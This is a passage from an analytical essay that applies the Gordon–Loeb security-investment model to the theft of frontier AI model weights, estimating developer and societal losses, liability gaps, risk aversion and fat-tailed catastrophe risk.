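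Index scores may not show which models customers will switch to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August 2026 that open models such as Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They noted fears that cheap open models would ruin the leading developers' profit margins. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent that quarter. A possible reason, according to Rolfes, is that large customers have built Claude into their software and regulatory compliance procedures, and would have to redo that work to change models.

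This loyalty also limits how many customers the developer would lose to a thief. If customers won't leave for an open model that is nearly as good at half the price, few will leave for a stolen copy from a supplier they have less reason to trust. Customers who would leave for the open model would be gone within months even without a theft. Either way, the loss from a stolen copy of a released model looks modest.

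The developer's loss would be larger if the thief published the weights. Amodei (2026) points out in *Our position on open-weights models* that such models cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. Cloud companies that already have chips and customers could offer a leaked model immediately if they were willing to take the legal risk, and competition would push its price down towards the cost of running it.

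### Lost profit over a short exclusive period

A simple calculation shows how much the developer's loss depends on the length of that period. Suppose a developer earns $16.8 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 44 percent, which comes to about $80 million of gross profit a day. Suppose also that all of this revenue depends on the stolen model, and that the theft costs the developer a fixed 10 or 50 percent of its sales until an open model catches up. After that, the developer would have lost those sales anyway. Both percentages are invented, the first for a thief who sells access quietly and the second for a public leak.

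| Exclusive period left | Profit lost if 10% of sales go | Profit lost if 50% of sales go |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $0.24 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | $0.51 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December) | $0.75 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 177 days (Ergo on 3 December) | $1.4 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 365 days | $2.9 billion | $14.7 billion |

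Discounting hardly matters over such short periods. Growth in revenue would raise the figures, especially in the last two rows. But a large developer sells several models, so the theft of one would affect only part of its revenue.

At 93 days and 10 percent, even a certain theft would justify at most $275 million of additional security under the 37 percent bound. The upper estimate for Anthropic's month of delay, $860 million of profit in a single quarter, is more than the theft itself would have cost. Either the delay cost much less than that, or Anthropic must have expected a theft to cost it far more than three months of lost sales, or must have put weight on harm to others.

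### When the lead grows instead of fading

The calculation assumes that the thief takes a model already on sale. The case for a large loss concerns unreleased models, which Raschka's figures don't cover. He notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes a model of this kind. By August 2026 Anthropic had two unreleased successors to its Mythos 5 model, and its researchers were using the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI models improve the next ones, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A rival that stole the model doing this work would gain a product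 to sell and a faster way to make its own models.

Suppose, for example, that a developer is six months ahead of a rival and that its unreleased model doubles the speed of its research. After a year, the developer has made two years' worth of ordinary progress and the rival only one, so the lead has grown to 18 months. If the rival steals the model at the start and can use it equally well, its research speeds up too, and the lead stays at six months. The developer's lead is then 12 months shorter after one year than it would have been without the theft, and 24 months shorter after two. If the stolen model has already been released, by contrast, the damage stops once open models catch up.

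Market value allows a rough estimate of what a lost lead is worth. Rolfes describes a faster growth path that would justify the June valuation of $965 billion, and a slower base case in which Anthropic would be worth $550 billion to $875 billion. The middle of that range is about $250 billion below the June valuation. If a theft made the base case ten percentage points more likely and the faster path ten points less likely, it would cost Anthropic's investors about $25 billion. That is more than 30 times the loss from three months of reduced sales.

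The value is even more sensitive to a lasting fall in prices. In Rolfes's worst case, gross margins are below 35 percent, growth is slower, and Anthropic is worth only $180 billion to $290 billion. A 14 percent price cut would reduce a 44 percent margin to 35 percent. A single leaked model is unlikely to keep prices that low, since better models would soon replace it, but a theft that let a rival keep up from then on might.

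The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, suggests that Chinese developers could distil a stolen unreleased model into smaller, cheaper ones and use them to undercut American companies. The thief could then compete without having enough chips to sell the full model to the public, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect the developer's loss to be small.

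Distilled models are cheap to run, but a rival doing research with a stolen model would still need a great deal of computing power for experiments and for training new models. The weights also don't contain everything a developer knows about training, so a rival may not be able to use the model as productively as its owner does. The model may also be less of an advance than outsiders imagine. Anthropic described the stronger of its two unreleased models as a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller leap than an earlier model.

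These objections make 12 months seem too high an estimate of the lead lost to most thieves, but a much smaller loss could still be expensive. At $25 billion for a ten-point change in the odds, a theft that shifted them by one point would cost the developer $2.5 billion, nearly as much as the table gives for a public leak with 64 days of exclusivity left. Even this smaller loss assumes that the thief competes with the developer. An intelligence agency that used an unreleased model only to break into foreign networks could do enormous damage without taking any of the developer's customers.

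## What a theft costs everyone else

All the losses counted so far fall on the developer. A thief can also use a stolen model to harm people who have never dealt with the company. This harm is an externality, an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it, and the original Gordon–Loeb model does not count it. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou replaced the firm's loss with the total loss to society. In their version, the ceiling on security spending can be several times the developer's own expected loss.

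### The formula with everyone's losses

The externality ratio, γ, is the loss a breach causes to others divided by the loss it causes to the firm. If the firm's potential loss is L, the total is (1 + γ)L, and the best spending for society maximises

[v − S(z, v)](1 + γ)L − z

This is the original problem with a larger loss, so the same proof gives the same kind of bound when S is log-convex:

z* ≤ (1 + γ)vL/e

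Here vL is still the firm's own expected loss. The ceiling is 37 percent of vL if outsiders lose nothing, and 74 percent if they lose as much as the firm. Once γ exceeds e − 1, about 1.72, the firm bears less than 37 percent of the total loss and the ceiling exceeds 100 percent of vL, which is more than a firm that counted only its own losses would ever spend.

In the four authors' example, which uses a class I function with v = 0.64, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, a firm that could lose $400,000 in a breach does best by spending $60,000 on security. If the breach would also cost outsiders $400,000, the best amount for society is $126,274, so the firm spends 52 percent too little. Spending the full amount would leave the firm about $19,400 worse off and everyone else about $46,900 better off.

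Losses to outsiders can also justify security that a firm would rationally skip. In the earlier class II example with v = 0.9 and the same potential loss, the first dollar saved the firm 38 cents, so its best budget was zero. If outsiders lose nine times as much as the firm, that dollar saves $3.79 in total. The best budget for society is then about $1.27 million, or 3.5 times the firm's expected loss.

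Counting outsiders' losses raises the ceiling on security spending by no more than 37 percent of the expected value of those losses, but it can raise the best budget by more. With the class I function, v = 0.25 and L = $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if it counts only its own losses. If outsiders also expect to lose $100,000, society's best budget is $41,421, or 41 percent of the outsiders' expected loss.

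### Who else loses

The most discussed outside loss is misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), a paper on the risk of engineered pandemics, points out that nobody can stop people who have the weights from removing these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a thief doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give a developer reason to be careful.

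A second kind of loss is strategic. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a scenario in which a state that wants to become a superpower steals a very capable model from an American developer. The size of this loss depends on which countries are counted. A military advantage for the thief is a loss to the United States, but a calculation for the whole world would also have to include the thief's gain.

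Other developers may also lose sales to whoever sells the stolen model, but much of this loss is a transfer. If a leak forces developers to charge their customers $1 billion a year less, the customers keep that $1 billion. A strict calculation would subtract this gain, which could make γ negative for a purely commercial theft and put society's ceiling below the firm's. The saving might not last, because developers who expect their models to be stolen have less reason to pay for new ones.

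Nobody seems to have measured γ for weights. The closest evidence may be a study of NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that spread to companies worldwide. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that the attack hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The eight companies reported losses of about $1.8 billion, and by a conservative estimate their customers lost another $7.3 billion. This gives a γ of about 4 and a social ceiling of 184 percent of the eight companies' own expected loss.

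However, an AI developer is less like Maersk than like the US National Security Agency. NotPetya spread easily partly because it used EternalBlue, a hacking tool built by the agency and leaked two months earlier by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Others bore the whole $9.1 billion in damage. The leak wasn't the only cause, since NotPetya also used a tool that was already circulating among hackers, and many firms hadn't installed a fix that Microsoft had released. Still, the case shows that the owner's loss can be a poor measure of the damage from a stolen digital capability.

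For weights, γ depends on what the thief does. The table combines some of the private losses estimated earlier with invented losses for everyone else. The developer's loss in the last row is also invented.

| What happens to the weights | Developer's loss | Others' loss | γ | Society's ceiling, as a share of the developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival quietly sells access for 93 days | $0.75 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.33 | 49% |
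| The thief publishes them, 93 days before open models catch up | $3.7 billion | $10 billion | 2.7 | 136% |
| A rival uses an unreleased model to catch up | $25 billion | $50 billion | 2 | 110% |
| An intelligence agency uses them for hacking | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 100 | 3,716% |

The percentage in the last row is very large mostly because it is calculated by dividing by a small private loss. The total loss is smaller than in the row above.

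A developer that faces several kinds of thief also can't average their ratios. If a quiet seller and an intelligence agency were equally likely, the correct γ would be the sum of the outside losses divided by the sum of the developer's losses, $10.25 billion over $0.85 billion, or about 12. Averaging the two ratios would give about 50. It is safer to estimate the developer's loss and the outside loss separately and add them.

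### Do developers already have enough reason to spend?

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo argues that market forces will not produce enough security. (Nevo also worked on RAND's 2024 report, so the two sources aren't independent.) His first reason is that companies bear only a fraction of the harm. He gives the example of sabotage in which a foreign adversary plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a future war, which doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime. An undetected theft could also leave profits unharmed.

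Nevo's second reason is that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its competitors don't. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) agree in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that developers may see security as a constraint that slows them down, and may invest less if they believe their peers are also investing less.

Competition adds to the problem of outside losses because security costs a firm more than it costs society. When security work delays a product and customers go to a rival, the developer loses their business but the rival gains it. If each dollar of security in the 2015 example also costs the firm 50 cents in profits that move to rivals, the firm's best budget falls from $60,000 to about $30,600. Society's best is still $126,274, so the shortfall grows from 52 to 76 percent. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this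 extra cost because none would lose customers to a rival that had skipped the work, though foreign rivals might be exempt.

Mitch and colleagues also give the case against government intervention. Developers want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, several have published security commitments, and many have the money and expertise to carry them out. They add that, unlike in the nuclear or electricity industries, there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing great harm to the public.

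A firm can bear some of the outside loss through damage to its reputation. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers hurt by NotPetya became more likely to end their relationships with the suppliers the attack had hit. But those customers knew which supplier had failed them. If a state steals weights and nobody notices, the developer's reputation doesn't suffer. Even after a public theft, most victims of misuse might not be customers, so they would have no business to withdraw.

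Damage to the firm's reputation would also have to shift a large share of the outside losses back to the firm. When those losses are many times the firm's own, the firm has to bear at least 37 percent of them for its expected loss to match or exceed society's spending ceiling. If it bears 10 percent, the ceiling is still more than three times the firm's expected loss.

The total loss from a theft is probably smaller when people can already download a similar model, but γ may not change. In the earlier estimate, a thief who took 10 percent of a developer's sales cost it about $8 million of profit a day until open models caught up. Suppose misuse of the stolen model costs outsiders $10 million a day more than misuse of the best open one. Then γ is 1.25 whether open models catch up in a month or a year. A shorter period lowers the budget in dollars, but society's ceiling stays at 83 percent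 of the developer's expected loss. Some harms also don't build up day by day. If the stolen model can help with a major attack and no open model can, a few weeks may be long enough for someone to carry it out.

The security that developers have promised is only weak evidence that they underspend. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had made no concrete commitment for comparable models. But if the next security level costs more than the total loss it would prevent, to the developer and everyone else, society shouldn't want the developer to buy it.

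### Why lawsuits do not close the gap

In principle, courts could solve the problem by making developers pay for the harm. If victims always recovered their full losses, those losses would become part of λ, and the developer's best security budget would also be the best one for society.

American law gives victims a possible claim in negligence. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law requires reasonable care not to enable a criminal to do harm. He cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. He says product liability wouldn't apply to weights stolen from storage, because the developer never sold or distributed them.

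The victim still has to connect the harm to the theft. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a woman whose bank login is stolen by a criminal using an AI system. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If the model's weights were stolen, she would also have to know about the theft and show that better security would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the rules on proving causation when a defendant was clearly careless, but that helps only a victim who knows whom to sue. A thief abroad creates further difficulties, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that the law on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harms is still underdeveloped.

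Suppose outsiders lose 100 times as much as the developer, and the developer compensates them in full after one theft in ten. Its expected loss is then 11 times as large as it would be without compensation, but the developer still bears only 11 percent of the total.

Farrow and Szanton, in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (2016), used American court cases to judge how much of the loss that data breaches cause others the law makes firms pay for. Two of the rulings they relied on favoured the firms, and higher courts later overturned both.

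In 2012, hackers allegedly took the personal details of more than 24 million customers of the online shop Zappos. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the claims of customers who had not shown that anyone had misused their data. The appeals court reversed that decision in *In re Zappos.com* (Friedland, 2018), holding that a substantial risk of identity theft was enough to sue. *Ninth Circuit further entrenches circuit split over standing in data breach cases* (Data Protection Report, 2018) counted four federal appeals courts that took this view and three that rejected it. In 2021, the US Supreme Court moved the law back in firms' favour, ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that a risk of future harm alone doesn't entitle people to sue for damages in federal court.

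The other ruling concerned UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital group. According to Justia's *Dittman v. UPMC (majority)*, thieves allegedly took data on all 62,000 current and former employees and used it to file fraudulent tax returns. In 2015 the trial court rejected the employees' negligence claim, partly on the grounds that firms already have an incentive to protect confidential information because any breach disrupts their operations. People now make much the same argument about AI developers. The state's supreme court disagreed in 2018, holding that an employer must take reasonable care of such data and that employees can recover purely financial losses.

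These reversals weaken Farrow and Szanton's evidence that firms escape the cost of data breaches, but they help victims of stolen weights much less. UPMC's employees had to give it their data as a condition of employment, and a breached company usually has a list of the people in its files. Victims of a stolen model may have no connection with the developer, and nobody has a list of them. The process is also slow. Six years after the Zappos breach, the courts were still deciding whether the customers could sue.

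Even if every victim won in court, a firm can't pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three sets of precautions. The last two columns show the cost to the developer and to society if the developer has to pay for any harm, however careful it was.

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining chance of harm | Cost plus developer's expected liability | Cost plus total expected harm |
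|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The developer does best with the basic precautions, although society would gain another $1.6 billion from the comprehensive ones. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, under which a careful developer may owe nothing, and argues that this rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive precautions. The developer can justify the advanced ones, which cost $50 million and might remove the liability. But it can't justify the comprehensive ones on financial grounds alone, because they cost $200 million and its expected liability is only $100 million if it does nothing.

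This limit matters less for the richest developers. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could pay for a lot of harm, although its market value isn't cash and would fall after a disaster. For such a company, the difficulty of tracing harm to a theft is probably the larger gap, except when losses are extreme.

Compulsory insurance is one way to raise the limit. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* proposes that developers who release weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for damage above a set threshold, whoever causes it. It also proposes requiring those who release weights to buy insurance. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to trace the harm to the stolen model, and insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

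### Whose expected loss?

The formula's ceiling on spending therefore depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a developer's own expected loss is $200 million and γ is 4, as for the companies that NotPetya hit. The ceiling is $74 million if only the developer's loss counts and $368 million if everyone's does. A budget of $100 million could therefore be far too small for the public even though it would be too much for the shareholders.

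A developer can choose to count the public's losses, but its shareholders would pay for the extra security. Otherwise a government has to require the spending or pay for it. Mitch and colleagues expect binding rules to achieve the most security and to impose the heaviest burden on companies. Nevo wants the US government to help build data centres at SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. That could be reasonable for the country even if no developer could justify it to its investors, so a security budget given as a percentage of expected loss has to specify whose loss it counts.

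## Losses too large or too uncertain for an expected value

Somebody who calls the loss from stolen weights unbounded could mean any of four things, and they affect the Gordon–Loeb model differently.

| Claim | Assumption it affects | Effect on the 37 percent bound |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is very large | None, if the firm could absorb it | The ceiling is high but still valid |
| Nobody knows how large the loss is | The firm can put a number on the loss | The firm needs an average of the possible losses |
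| The average loss is infinite | The loss is finite | The ceiling is infinite and rules nothing out |
| The loss would end the firm | The firm is risk-neutral | The best spending can exceed the ceiling |

A firm that doesn't know how large a loss would be can still use the Gordon–Loeb model if it can average over the possibilities. For example, a risk-neutral firm that thinks a theft is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $99 billion can set λ at $50 billion.

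Gordon and Loeb's upper limit on λ excludes the last two cases, but they never say how high it is. They argue that above this limit, a decision maker would rather lose the expected value for certain than risk the full loss. But anyone who dislikes risk has that preference about losses of any size. How much more than the expected value they would pay to avoid the risk changes with the size of the loss and depends on how much they own.

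### A loss that could end the firm

Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function, which gives the value a person or firm places on each level of wealth. A common choice is the natural logarithm, under which losing half of one's wealth is equally bad whether one starts with $1,000 or $1 billion.

Suppose a firm worth 100, in any unit, has a 10 percent chance of losing 90. Its average utility is

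0.9 ln(100) + 0.1 ln(10) = ln(79.4)

The firm is therefore as well off as if it had 79.4 for certain, and would pay up to 20.6 to remove the risk, more than twice the expected loss of 9. The HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* calls the 79.4 the certainty equivalent, and the difference between it and the average outcome of 91 the risk premium.

The firm would pay at most 20.6 for perfect protection. The best amount to spend on imperfect protection is lower, but it can still exceed the bound. Suppose each unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and a risk-neutral firm facing that proportion would spend the full 37 percent of its expected loss, or 3.3. The firm with logarithmic utility would spend about 6.3, or 70 percent of its expected loss. The breach function is log-convex, so the excess comes entirely from risk aversion.

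A firm worth 1,000 would pay only 9.4 to remove the same risk. The premium is even smaller for the largest developers. The earlier estimate of the loss from a rival catching up by stealing an unreleased model was $25 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion would pay $2.52 billion to remove a 10 percent chance of that loss, which has an expected cost of $2.5 billion. Risk aversion matters much more if the developer is small or if a theft would lead a government to shut the company down.

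The amount a company will spend to remove a risk also depends on who sets the budget. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022) describes a rule of thumb from oil exploration that sets a unit's risk tolerance at about a quarter of its annual budget. The larger the tolerance, the closer the unit is to being risk-neutral. Suppose a company with a $40 billion budget, whose security department has a $2 billion budget, faces a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion. Under the exponential utility function usually used with this measure, the department would pay up to $247 million to remove the risk, while the company would pay at most $105 million. The paper warns about this kind of inconsistency, in which one manager rejects an investment that others in the same firm would accept.

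Security staff may not be consistently risk-averse. *Measuring Attitude* (2016) describes an experiment in which security professionals avoided risk when the chance of a loss was 15 percent or less, but sought it when the chance was 50 percent. Someone with those preferences would overspend on protection against an unlikely theft and underspend on protection against a likely one. However, people may not make the same choices with a company's budget as they do between lotteries in an experiment.

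### When risk aversion lowers spending

Huang, Hu and Behara (2008), in *An economic analysis of the optimal information security investment*, worked out the Gordon–Loeb problem for a risk-averse firm. As Huang (2010) summarises the results in *Optimal Investment in Information Security*, the firm should spend nothing if the potential loss is below some minimum. Above that minimum, the best amount to spend rises with the potential loss and may come close to it, but never exceeds it.

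That limit is much looser than 37 percent of the expected loss. For the example firm worth 100, the potential loss is 90 and the risk-neutral ceiling is 3.3. Huang understates the difference by describing the 37 percent as a share of the potential loss.

Gordon and Loeb wrote in a footnote that the best amount to spend on security would increase with risk aversion. Huang and colleagues found that it doesn't necessarily increase, because security costs money whether or not it works. A firm that pays for it and suffers a breach anyway is even worse off than if it hadn't paid.

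Suppose the firm worth 100 has a 90 percent chance of losing 90, and can pay 5 to lower that chance to 80 percent. A risk-neutral firm would pay, because doing so cuts its expected loss by 9. A firm with logarithmic utility would refuse. Paying would lower its certainty equivalent from 12.6 to 9.0, because a breach would still be the most likely outcome and would leave it with 5 instead of 10. A small developer that expects a capable state to get through most defences could be in this position. A developer worth a trillion dollars wouldn't be, unless its security budget were a large share of what it would have left after a theft.

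### An average that depends on the cap

For some distributions of losses, the average depends almost entirely on the rarest and worst cases. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^a

where a smaller exponent a means that extreme losses are more common. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a theft costs the world at least $1 billion and that a is 0.5. Half of thefts then cost more than $4 billion, one in ten costs more than $100 billion, and one in a hundred costs more than $10 trillion. A loss a hundred times as large is only a tenth as likely, so the larger losses contribute more to the average than the smaller ones do.

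Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, calls a distribution with this exponent "extremely fat, or obese". Its average is infinite, as it is for any exponent of 1 or less, unless someone sets a cap on the possible loss. With a minimum loss of $1 billion and an exponent of 0.5, the average in billions of dollars is exactly the square root of the cap in billions. The last column of the table assumes a 10 percent chance of theft.

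| Largest possible loss | Median loss | Average loss | 37 percent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3.3 billion | $10 billion | $0.37 billion |
| $1 trillion | $3.8 billion | $32 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $10 trillion | $3.9 billion | $100 billion | $3.7 billion |
| $100 trillion | $4.0 billion | $316 billion | $11.6 billion |

Raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion hardly changes the loss from a typical theft, but it multiplies the spending ceiling by ten, and nobody can observe the cap. The table treats losses above the cap as impossible. If they can happen but are counted as equal to the cap, the average loss roughly doubles, to $62 billion for a cap of $1 trillion and $631 billion for a cap of $100 trillion.

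With an exponent of 1.5 instead, the average would be about $3 billion with either cap, and the problem would disappear. Estimating the exponent requires data on extreme losses, which are rare by definition. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of such distributions in environmental economics, gives the example of American hurricanes. The normal distribution that best fits the damage from past storms implies that only one storm in a hundred should cost more than $31.1 billion, yet three of the 71 storms up to 2017 did. Conte and Kelly also point out that when extreme losses are this common, the worst loss so far is a poor guide to the next record. For the theft of frontier weights, there are no past losses to use as data.

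The developer's own loss is easier to cap, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1.75 trillion faced the same distribution, with its losses capped at that value, its average loss would be about $83 billion. Being unable to observe the cap is mainly a problem for a government, or for a developer that chooses to count harm to the public.

The best budget also depends less on the cap than the ceiling does. Suppose each $1 billion of security removes 63 percent of the remaining risk. Raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion then raises the ceiling from $1.2 billion to $11.6 billion, but it raises the best budget only from $1.15 billion to $3.45 billion, because little risk is left after the first few billion dollars.

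With no cap at all, the developer can't use the formula to choose a budget. No finite spending makes a theft impossible in the model, so the remaining expected loss is infinite at any budget. The net gain is also infinite, whether the developer spends $1 or $1 billion.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that an expected value can be infinite even when the worst outcome is losing everything, which is a finite loss in dollars. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

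1. Suppose the future growth of consumption follows a normal distribution, in which extreme outcomes are very rare, but nobody knows how widely it spreads. Researchers have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for every spread they can't rule out, extreme outcomes become much more likely than under any normal distribution. More data reduce this effect but never remove it.

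2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the utility functions that economists usually choose, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

3. As the disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises. The average value of one more guaranteed unit in the future is therefore infinite.

Pindyck illustrates this with two distributions for global warming, the second of which is a Pareto distribution. Both give roughly a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045 percent under the first and 1.7 percent under the second. He assumes a simple relationship between temperature and consumption and a typical degree of risk aversion. Under the first distribution, an extra unit of consumption is then worth on average 13 times as much as it would be without warming,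 while under the Pareto distribution the average is infinite.

Taken literally, the result means that society should give up nearly all its income to limit warming even slightly. Pindyck doubts that anyone would take it literally. He argues that an extra unit of consumption can't have infinite value, because consumption close to zero usually means death, and people place a very high but finite value on avoiding death. With this limit, willingness to pay is also finite, and it can even be higher for the distribution with fewer extremes.

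Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He put a floor under consumption himself, and argued that removing the infinity leaves a very large number that depends on where the economist sets the limit. Conte and Kelly report a calculation that supports him. It is worth paying 10 percent of consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption can't fall below 0.5 percent of its current level, and 99 percent if the floor is one ten-millionth of the current level. Modern experience doesn't help to choose between the two floors.

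Another reply is that an infinite value for the first unit of protection doesn't justify unlimited protection. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that when Weitzman's measure applies, society should devote only a finite amount to protection. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, objects that this reasoning assumes the protection is certain to work. If it might fail in the worst cases, the total willingness to pay can be infinite as well. Security for weights is closer to Millner's case, since it makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage if one happens.

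Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts Weitzman's point that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Millner finds the objection to the utility function the most convincing reply. He adds that accepting it leaves the hard ethical question of how much a society should value avoiding a catastrophe.

Weitzman also allows an exception for a risk that affects only a small part of what somebody owns. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies would lose only a small part of their holdings if one AI developer failed, so they have little reason to want that developer to be very cautious on their behalf. The exception doesn't apply to a country that fears an engineered pandemic.

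The 37 percent bound therefore still holds, but it may give little guidance. A government that would pay $10 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic theft in effect sets λ at $1 trillion. If the spending is small compared with the country's wealth, the government can use that figure in the formula and the bound applies as usual. But another government could reasonably choose $100 billion or $50 trillion, and its spending ceiling would change in proportion.

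### When a rough number is enough

A developer can sometimes make the right decision without knowing how large the loss would be. The indivisible project in the earlier example costs $30 billion and lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50 to 5 percent, so it is worth buying if the potential loss is above about $67 billion. A developer who is confident that the loss would exceed that amount doesn't need to know whether it would be $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

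Conte and Kelly make a similar point about the climate. In one well-known model, eliminating carbon emissions costs 7.4 percent of world output. If a calculation with finite losses justifies spending at least that much, it leads to the same policy as the dismal theorem.

This works only if there is a most protective option with a known price. A developer that can always buy a little more protection has no natural stopping point.

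### Limiting the probability instead

A developer could avoid having to estimate the expected loss by setting the highest chance of theft it will accept and buying the cheapest security that keeps the chance within that limit. RAND's security levels are similar targets.

The weakness of this rule is that somebody still has to choose the target, and the choice implies a value for the loss. Suppose again that each $1 billion of security removes 63 percent of the remaining risk, and that an attack is certain and would have a 50 percent chance of success today. Lowering the chance of theft to 1 percent costs $3.9 billion, and lowering it to 0.1 percent costs $6.2 billion. For a risk-neutral developer, stopping at 1 percent is the best choice only if a theft would cost $100 billion, and stopping at 0.1 percent is best only if it would cost $1 trillion.

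If security is ten times as expensive, reaching 1 percent costs $39 billion and makes sense only if a theft would cost $1 trillion. A developer that keeps the same target whatever it costs may spend far too much. Conte and Kelly describe the same problem with a fixed limit on warming, such as 2°C. If the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected, meeting the limit costs more but brings no more benefit, and sticking to it makes people worse off.

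A target is also hard to check, since confirming even a 1 percent yearly limit would take the 300 clean developer-years calculated earlier.

Financial companies often use a related measure called value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed with only a given small probability. *Cybersecurity Economics* applies it to the security budget of an international financial organisation. If a developer has a 10 percent chance of suffering a theft, its value-at-risk at the 5 percent level is the median loss from a theft. In the Pareto example this is $3.8 billion with a cap of $1 trillion and $4.0 billion with a cap of $100 trillion. The measure barely depends on the cap, but it also leaves out the catastrophes that made the loss worth worrying about. If the chance of theft falls to 4 percent, the value-at-risk is zero, even if a theft could cost $100 trillion.

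Millner mentions several rules for cases in which nobody knows the probabilities. A well-known rule of this kind is minimax regret, under which the decision maker works out how far each choice could fall short of the best alternative and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Suppose the potential loss in the $30 billion example could be either $20 billion or $1 trillion. Buying the project would waste $21 billion if the lower figure is right, while not buying it would forgo a net gain of $420 billion if the higher one is, so under this rule the developer should buy. If the higher figure is instead $100 billion, not buying would forgo only $15 billion, and the developer should not buy. The developer no longer needs to know how likely each loss is, but its decision still depends on the largest loss it chooses to consider.

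## Attackers who respond to the defence

The budgets so far assume that an attacker behaves the same way however well the developer protects its weights. An analyst can recalculate them with a different threat probability, t, but t does not change with the developer's own spending. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real attackers adapt when a firm adds security, and write that "our analysis does not consider the game theoretic aspects of information security".

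Better security might discourage an attacker, which would lower t, or it might lead the attacker to try more often. In a model that allows for both responses, the best budget can rise to nearly the whole expected loss or fall to zero.

### Security that discourages attempts

Matsuura (2009), in *Productivity Space of Information Security in an Extension of the Gordon-Loeb's Investment Model*, separates measures that make attacks fail from measures that stop attacks from happening. Kanai and Matsuura's examples of the second kind include firewalls, limits on how fast a visitor can send requests, and proof-of-work, which makes a visitor's computer do a demanding calculation before the server responds. An attacker who encounters these measures may give up.

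In Matsuura's model, spending z lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds to v^(αz+1), as in class II. It also lowers the chance of an attempt to t^(θz+1), where θ measures how productive spending is against threats. (Matsuura calls it β, which already has another meaning in class I.) The expected loss becomes

vtλ·e^(−rz), where r = α·ln(1/v) + θ·ln(1/t)

This is still exponential decay, only faster, so the 37 percent limit holds, but different assets become worth protecting. In the earlier class II example with v = 0.9, a loss of $800,000 and an even chance of an attempt, the firm should spend nothing. If spending also reduces threats, and is as productive against them as against vulnerability (θ = α = 0.00001), the best budget is about $132,000, just under 37 percent of the expected loss. More generally, Matsuura finds that a firm should concentrate on moderately vulnerable information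 when θ is low and α is high, should concentrate on the most vulnerable information when θ is high, and should spend nothing when both are low.

This seems to favour protecting weights that a capable state could probably steal today, because they are in the most vulnerable group. But if the state is certain to try, t is 1, and t^(θz+1) stays at 1 however much the developer spends. The attacker in this model also never tries harder in response to better security.

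### An attacker who chooses how often to try

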